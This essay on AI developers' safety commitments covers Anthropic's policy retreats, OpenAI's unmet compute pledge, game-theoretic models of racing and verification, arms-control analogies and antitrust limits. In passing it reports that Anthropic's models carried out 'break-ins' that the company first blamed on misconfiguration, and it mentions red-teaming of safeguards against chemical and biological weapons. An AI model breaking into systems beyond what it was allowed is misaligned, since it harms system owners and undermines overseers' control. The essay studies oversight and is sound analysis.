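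This looks like time inconsistency, but Karnofsky says that promising to pause unilaterally was a mistake from the start, and that Anthropic learned this from experience. An outsider can't easily tell which explanation is right, because a company would publish the same document whether it had learned something or had given up a promise that became too hard to keep. Both explanations fit Anthropic's decision to keep the safeguards it could manage and drop the one that might have stopped it from developing new models. Karnofsky's explanation would be more credible if people with nothing to gain from the change had approved it.

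Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite, but came to think it was better to be honest than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. They had never thought a real pause was likely. But they point out that a developer would have faced intense public scrutiny for releasing an unsafe model despite the old pledge. A risk report that admits to high risk and defends the release anyway will attract much less.

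Anthropic has done well so far on the goals that replaced the pledge. One goal was that, by January 2027, its own methods for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons would match those of all the outsiders in its reward programme. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic achieved this on 6 October. Anthropic had said that it was moderately confident about this goal, and companies will keep more of their promises if they promise what they can probably do. Anthropic also sets these goals and grades its own progress on them.

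### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported the same month that the team had never received the promised share.

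The promise was more modest than it sounded because it fixed the amount of computing power in July 2023. If OpenAI's total later grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2%. OpenAI also set no yearly minimum, so it could always say that the team would get its share later. It had not promised to publish figures, so outsiders learned about the shortfall only from people who had worked there.

Anthropic announced its changes and gave its reasons, which makes the changes easier to criticise. OpenAI's promise failed without an announcement, through a series of decisions about who could use which chips. A better promise would have specified a number of chip-hours for each quarter and let an evaluator check the records.

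### What could hold a developer to its word

**Contracts with evaluators.** An evaluator may have little to gain from suing a developer that breaks a contract. METR works without payment, so it could hardly claim large financial losses if a developer withdrew its access. It could ask a court to order access, but the training run might end before the judge decided. The parties can also agree to weaker terms at any time. And a contract binds a developer only to the terms it was willing to sign, which in OpenAI's case offered less access than Altman had pledged.

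The most useful clause is probably one that lets the evaluator announce any breach or change of terms, since the evaluator can do this immediately and without going to court. Similarly, Anthropic's policy lets the outside reviewers of its risk reports publish their concerns about the company's conduct during the review, though they may not disclose confidential information.

**Board powers.** Anthropic's board must approve every change to the scaling policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that the company set up to hold it accountable. This rule did not prevent the largest retreat, version 3.0, which the board approved. The Trust can't veto a change. Its most important power is to appoint directors. In 2024 Time reported that the Trust would choose three of the five directors by that November, but Obsolete found only four directors on the company's website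 in May 2025.

Since April 2026 the Trust has had the power to request an outside review of a risk report, and the choice of reviewers requires its approval. That gives it more influence over information than over decisions. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also require board approval to release any model above a certain capability, which would be a small burden.

Even with full legal power, a board can hold a company to an expensive promise only if it can withstand the reaction of people who would lose money by it. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023. One of them was Toner, whose CSET paper Altman had complained about a few weeks earlier. He was back within five days, after investors objected and nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

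**Whistleblower protection.** A penalty deters a company only if somebody is likely enough to discover the breach. Suppose breaking a promise saves $100 million but would cost $500 million if discovered. On average, the company gains by breaking it whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%. Employees can raise that chance more easily than any inspector, because they already know what the company is doing.

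Anthropic lets staff report breaches anonymously to more than one person, promises to protect them from retaliation, and gives its board a quarterly summary. It also promises not to use contracts that stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI used to require departing employees to sign such contracts or risk losing their shares, but abandoned the practice in May 2024 after journalists exposed it. Anthropic's protections are part of a voluntary policy, however, and the July 2026 revision reduced the number of employees who are sure to see an unredacted risk report. California's SB 53 also gives some safety staff legal protection.

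Whistleblowers can reveal a hidden breach, such as a team not getting the computing power it was promised, but they can't do much when a company changes its policy openly.

**Liability for false statements.** SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Anthropic may soon also be liable to investors, because it has filed the registration document for a stock market listing (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). Under US securities law, a company that misstates an important fact in that document can owe compensation to investors who lose money. For a company of Anthropic's size, this compensation could far exceed the fines under SB 53.

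The law works best for statements about what a company has already done. If Anthropic told investors that it had tested a model before release and it hadn't, they could prove it from the records. Deception is harder to prove when the statement is an opinion. Anthropic wrote to Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later retracted this. Someone calling that a deception would have to show that the company knew better when it wrote the letter.

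Investors also sue over lost money, not danger to the public. A safety failure that left the share price unchanged would give them no claim, and some might prefer that a company break an expensive promise. Most importantly, a company that promises a safeguard but says it may change its mind has made no false statement if it drops the safeguard a year later, so no law against false statements would have stopped version 3.0. To prevent such a change, a contract or statute would have to restrict it directly, for instance by keeping the old promise in force until someone outside the company had approved the new one.

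## Does it pay to commit before rivals do?

A developer that keeps a demanding promise may lose ground to a rival that never made one. In its essay of 30 November, OpenAI gave its own training pause as an example. InfoCom reports that the company paused even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Whether such a step benefits a developer depends on how rivals respond, which is the kind of question game theory studies.

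### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each choose between restraint and racing. The numbers below are invented and represent everything a developer cares about, including its own safety. Each cell lists the developer's result first and its rival's second.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Developer races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

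If the rival restrains itself, racing earns 4 instead of 3. If the rival races, racing earns 1 instead of 0. Racing is better either way, so both developers race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained themselves. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that each developer can check on the other. With probability d, the rival catches a cheat and starts racing too, which leaves both with 1. On average, cheating then earns

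4(1 − d) + d = 4 − 3d

The expected payoff from cheating is less than the 3 from mutual restraint when d, the chance that the rival detects the cheating, is above one third. Mutual restraint can therefore hold even if most cheating would go undetected. If the rival detects it so late that the cheater still gets 2.5, d has to be above two thirds.

Checks can sustain restraint between two developers, but however good they are, they give a developer no reason to stop racing while its rival continues. A developer that holds back while its rival races gets a payoff of 1 if it notices in time and joins in, and 0 otherwise. If d is the chance that it notices in time, its expected payoff is d, which is less than the 1 it would get by racing from the beginning.

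Access may also reveal valuable secrets to outsiders. If each side loses s as a result, an agreement leaves both with 3 − s, which is better than racing only when s is below 2.

With the same numbers, a developer needs less confidence in its rival to go first with access than to go first with a slowdown. Suppose granting access lowers its payoff by 0.5, and the rival follows with probability p. A developer that grants access but keeps racing until the rival agrees to mutual restraint gains on average if p is above 25%. One that grants access and also slows down at once needs p to be above 50%, because it gets nothing from the race if the rival keeps racing.

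### Why monitoring can defeat an agreement

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states spend so much on weapons when agreed limits would save them all money. They argue that a state could let inspectors see enough to rule out cheating, but the inspectors would also see things that would help their side in a war. An agreement therefore needs monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

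In the game, the share of cheats caught (d) and the loss from exposed secrets (s) rise together. Suppose s rises by 0.3 for every 10 percentage points of detection. Then s is 1 when inspectors catch a third of cheats and 2 when they catch two thirds, and any level of detection between those supports an agreement. If s rises by 0.7 instead, it reaches 2 when inspectors catch only 29% of cheats, which is less than the third needed, so no level of access works.

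Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three sets of negotiations:

- Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. Inspectors who could confirm that the programmes had ended would also have learned how to overthrow him.
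- Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They never limited armies or air forces, because that required inspections and Britain feared revealing how low its military stocks were.
- In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" for medium-range missiles, and then realised it couldn't accept them itself. The treaty of 1987 allowed narrower inspections, helped by a sensor that could identify a banned missile without exposing the design of permitted ones.

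The cases support the theory well because the same governments accepted or refused inspections depending on what the inspections would reveal. They are harder to apply to companies. A developer doesn't fear invasion, and a legislature can order two rivals in the same country to admit inspectors, which nobody could do to the United States and the Soviet Union. But the records that show whether a training run was safe often also show how to train the model, so the trade-off is likely to be severe. Anthropic's refusal to show METR its model architecture lowers s and may also lower d.

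Coe and Vaynman think a monitor that reveals only whether each side complied could avoid the trade-off, provided both sides trust it to report cheating and keep everything else secret. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could become such a monitor. The companies worry about evaluators who work for two developers at once for the same reasons that states have worried about inspectors.

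### Voluntary commitments in a simulated race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a longer race, in which two developers need about 100 steps to win a large prize. A careful developer spends a little on safety at each step and moves at speed 1, while a careless one spends nothing and moves at speed v. A careless winner may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains, with a probability r that grows with the number of steps at which it ignored safety.

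For a developer that is always careless, the outcome depends on where r falls relative to two thresholds. If r is below 1 − 1/v, both developers do better when both are careless. If r is above 1 − 1/(3v), both do better when both are careful, and care spreads. Between the two thresholds, both would still do better if both were careful, but carelessness spreads. With v = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%.

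Han and colleagues then let pairs of developers in their model promise each other to be careful. The promise counts only if both make it. A developer that breaks the promise loses speed as a punishment, but one that refuses to promise can race without penalty. The model tracks a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever is doing best.

| Chance of disaster | Better for the two developers | Most common behaviour when promises are possible |
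|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Racing | Refusing to promise, and racing openly |
| Lower part of 33–78% | Care | Promising, keeping the promise and punishing those who break it |
| Upper part of 33–78%, and above | Care | Being careful without any promise |

Players using the successful strategy in the second row are careful with a partner who also promises and race against anyone who refuses, so refusing brings no advantage. Punishing every careless developer, whether or not they had promised, also made developers in the model more careful, but it suppressed racing where racing was better for both. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some players promised and cheated anyway. Punishment by an outside institution produced similar results to punishment by rivals.

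These findings support voluntary commitments between developers that can observe each other, but the model leaves out harm to the public. A disaster only takes away the careless winner's prize, so racing can be the better choice even with a 30% chance of disaster. If the model included even part of the public's losses, racing would be the better choice in far fewer cases. The model also leaves out the burden of providing access for verification, because players notice broken promises without an inspector.

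Experiments give some idea of how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between a safe step and an unsafe one that was 1.5 times as long. Unsafe steps raised the chance of a setback for the winner, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would choose more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that attitudes to risk would matter, but neither prediction came true.

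The opponent did matter. In an analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. People who were behind also tended to take more risks than people who were ahead, although this result was statistically fragile. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so the experiment needs to be repeated. If the patterns hold up, a leader may get its rivals to take fewer risks by visibly slowing down, but not by only talking about it.

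### The "race to the top"

Amodei argues that a careful company should go first because it can change what its rivals want. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff and customers then pushes others to adopt it. He distinguishes this from racing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He asks new employees who joined because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

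In the game, this changes two payoffs. A developer that restrains itself alone gains staff and trust, and one that races alone loses them. If the first effect is worth more than 1, restraint becomes the better reply to a rival that races. If the second is also worth more than 1, restraint becomes the better reply to a rival that restrains itself. Both effects must be that large for restraint to be the better choice whatever the rival does. With only the first, one company would restrain itself and the other would race.

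The advantage is also temporary. Once every company has embedded evaluators, none can use them to attract staff, so a leader has to keep finding new practices. Rivals also have a reason to copy the part of a practice that job candidates notice. OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge on evaluators almost immediately, but gave its assessors less access than Anthropic gave METR.

Amodei admits a tension in the strategy, because the leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. He adds that the strategy still works for a company in second place, though less powerfully. A careful company could therefore give up some of its lead and keep some of its influence.

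### Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait

Anthropic's announcements of 30 November test this argument because they went beyond access. The first was that it would delay its next model's pretraining, the initial and longest phase of training, by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision.

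The company will use the time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. According to Mathur, it has already found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and it is moving its most sensitive training to highly restricted computing clusters. Mynavi News reports that smaller research projects continue, so the delay doesn't stop all capabilities work.

How much ground Anthropic loses by delaying depends on which rival it is compared with. If an American rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up half the lead. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of that lead. But OpenAI had stopped training its best models in September, so Anthropic probably lost less ground to its closest competitor than it would have a year earlier.

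The second measure is Anthropic's trial of a 14-day waiting period before a model that advances the frontier may help improve its successors. Amodei wants the law to require such a wait. Staff can still use the model for security and safety research during that time if internal checks find it safe to use. If the new model would make research 10% faster than its predecessor does, two weeks without it would set Anthropic back by little more than a day. The trial will show whether such a rule is workable, but it is hardly a sacrifice. It would become one if new models started to speed up research several times over.

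Investors didn't punish the company. WPXI reports that its shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45. Gupta cites a CNBC report of a smaller rise, about 9%, to just above $100. CNBC most likely took its figure earlier the same day, since a 9% rise from the previous close of $91.88 implied by WPXI's figures gives $100.15.

One day's trading is poor evidence that restraint pays. Anthropic had been on the stock market for only 11 days. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts its value at $2 trillion on the first day and about $1.3 trillion since, so the shares may have been recovering from that fall. Amodei also reported good commercial news in the essay, writing that Claude was helping Anthropic replace other companies' software. Mynavi News links this passage to a fall in the shares of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday.

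Scripps News also reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of advanced models. This claim is doubtful, because the same article says the company has kept releasing new models in recent months, and the other accounts of the essay mention only the delay in training.

### How rivals responded

OpenAI published its own essay within hours. Altman and Brockman proposed common standards and limits on superintelligence, but didn't match the delay or the 14-day wait. In reasoning close to the game's, they argue that shared standards would let companies keep building more capable models without putting the more cautious ones at a disadvantage. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies have acknowledged the competitive cost of slowing down.

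The September essay had brought quicker agreement to less demanding measures. Altman promised embedded evaluators, and Musk replied, "Dario is right." Google DeepMind's position is less clear. The newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge* lists Hassabis among the supporters of Amodei's proposal, while Outlook India reports that the company isn't endorsing a slowdown and still stresses staying at the frontier. Both accounts may be right, since a chief executive can praise pacing in general without slowing his own company.

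So far, rivals have copied Anthropic's promise of access much faster than its delay, as the game predicts, because access is less burdensome and doesn't require a company to fall behind. The race to the top has therefore worked best for measures that don't slow development.

### Self-interest, capture and too little restraint

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but says Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic" and that the company will revise them when they become inconvenient. Karpf points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing, and that Amodei wants the government to require tests Anthropic already runs. If rivals have to copy Anthropic's methods, they will pay for changes Anthropic has already made.

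Karpf wrote in September, before the delay, which did slow Anthropic down. But the company had raised $81 billion in its listing by then, and its share price rose on the news. A developer's self-interest is no reason to reject a useful safety measure, but the measure can be expected to last only while it suits the developer.

Karpf's second objection is that the industry will capture the people who are supposed to check it. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator who has the same skills and works in the same office for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there. If evaluators earned as much as Anthropic's staff, the money would probably come from people who had invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.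 METR accepts no payment from the companies, which addresses part of the objection, but it can't easily match their salaries. A ban on joining a company for a year or two after evaluating it would help, although it would also make evaluators harder to recruit.

Mowshowitz thinks the standard Anthropic sets in its "race to the top" is "still woefully inadequate", and that by racing towards superintelligence it induces others to race. He likes having recruits praise good policies to rival companies, but suspects that some candidates cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. This is a fair question, because fear of authoritarian rivals is an argument only against pausing alone.

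### What antitrust law allows

Developers could escape the game by agreeing to slow down together, but this may be illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a bare agreement between competitors to limit output, without weighing its benefits. Customers who lose money can sue for three times their losses. The European Union has a similar ban but exempts agreements that benefit consumers and restrict competition no more than necessary.

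A concern for safety is a weak defence in American antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous construction. The Supreme Court refused to consider this, because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public.

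Regulators also have reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between competitors. In 1969 the largest American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay equipment that reduces exhaust pollution. They had presented their arrangement as a way to share technology. AI companies could likewise use a safety agreement to keep out newcomers or put off expensive improvements.

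| Step | Probable position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| A company delays a model on its own and announces it | Lawful, if it has no understanding with its rivals |
| Companies share incident reports and test methods | Usually lawful, if they leave out prices and launch plans |
| A standards body writes common tests | Usually lawful, if the process is fair and open; courts weigh benefits against harm |
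| Rivals agree to delay training or cap capabilities | Risky, even if safety is the real motive |
| Rivals jointly ask Congress for a speed limit | Protected, even if the law would reduce competition |

A public promise to slow down if others do the same is hard to place in this table. It is a natural opening move in the game, but a regulator could treat it as an invitation to an illegal agreement. A company would be safer addressing the offer to the government. Congress could also exempt narrow safety agreements from antitrust law, with officials present when the companies negotiate. Amodei's plan for pacing would make either step easier because it gives governments a part in the coordination.

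Permission to cooperate wouldn't be enough to produce a deal. According to *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), two laboratories would have to settle what knowledge to share, how to write a contract without revealing secrets before signing, and how to check compliance without an arbiter. Frontier developers are few enough to identify partners easily, but each pair would still have to settle these questions. According to the paper, cooperation that speeds up AI could also increase the total expected damage. Any exemption from antitrust law should therefore cover agreements on safety but not joint work on capabilities.

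### The incentives of governments

Governments play a similar game with higher stakes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a country's security as

U = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ measures how much the rivalry matters. A country that gives up 2 units of capability alone loses 2 units of security. If its rival gives up 2 as well, the loss is 2 − 2ψ, which is zero when ψ is 1. A government that refuses to slow down alone could therefore accept an equal slowdown at little cost, if it could verify the other side's. The formula leaves out the danger of the AI itself, which is the main reason to want a slowdown at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) fears that officials could leave it out too, and accept a chance of losing control of 10% or more because falling behind seems worse.

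President Trump rejected Amodei's call in September. Alberto quotes Trump saying that "whoever wins AI wins." The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026) reports that he repeated the refusal on 29 September, the day he signed the voluntary White House accord. His attitude makes sense if AI is a contest with a single winner, but much less sense if the winning country can then lose control of the system it won with.

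China's reaction was also hostile. Alberto reports that the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". The criticism is partly propaganda, but the plan does ask China to cooperate while the United States keeps its export controls on advanced chips. A country that is behind may see an equal slowdown as an agreement to stay behind. If governments behave like the participants in the experiment, that country will also be more willing to take risks.

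After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). An incident channel is easy to accept because each side decides what to report and so reveals few secrets, but this also means the channel can't show whether either side is holding back. Political change may also create openings. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty over a change of leadership or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's summary.

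An agreement with inspections would be harder to reach but probably more stable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification makes it hard for a country that breaks the agreement to build a large lead, so it has less to gain by breaking it. In the two-developer game, verification would lower the 4 that a lone racer gets.

Without an agreement, export controls can reduce how much of their lead American developers lose by slowing down. Suppose American developers halve their pace for a year while Chinese developers keep theirs. The Americans lose six months of their lead, which is all of a six-month lead or half of a twelve-month one. If export controls also slow the Chinese developers by a quarter that year, the Americans lose only three months. Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills on chips and export controls for this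 purpose. Mowshowitz, who thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, also supports the bills.

The controls give the United States time but don't secure China's agreement to slow down. The better they work, the less China trusts an offer to slow down together, and the more reason it has to develop its own chips. They also protect the lead only if American developers spend the time on safety. If those developers keep racing each other, the controls make the United States safer from China but don't reduce the danger that makes Amodei want to slow down.
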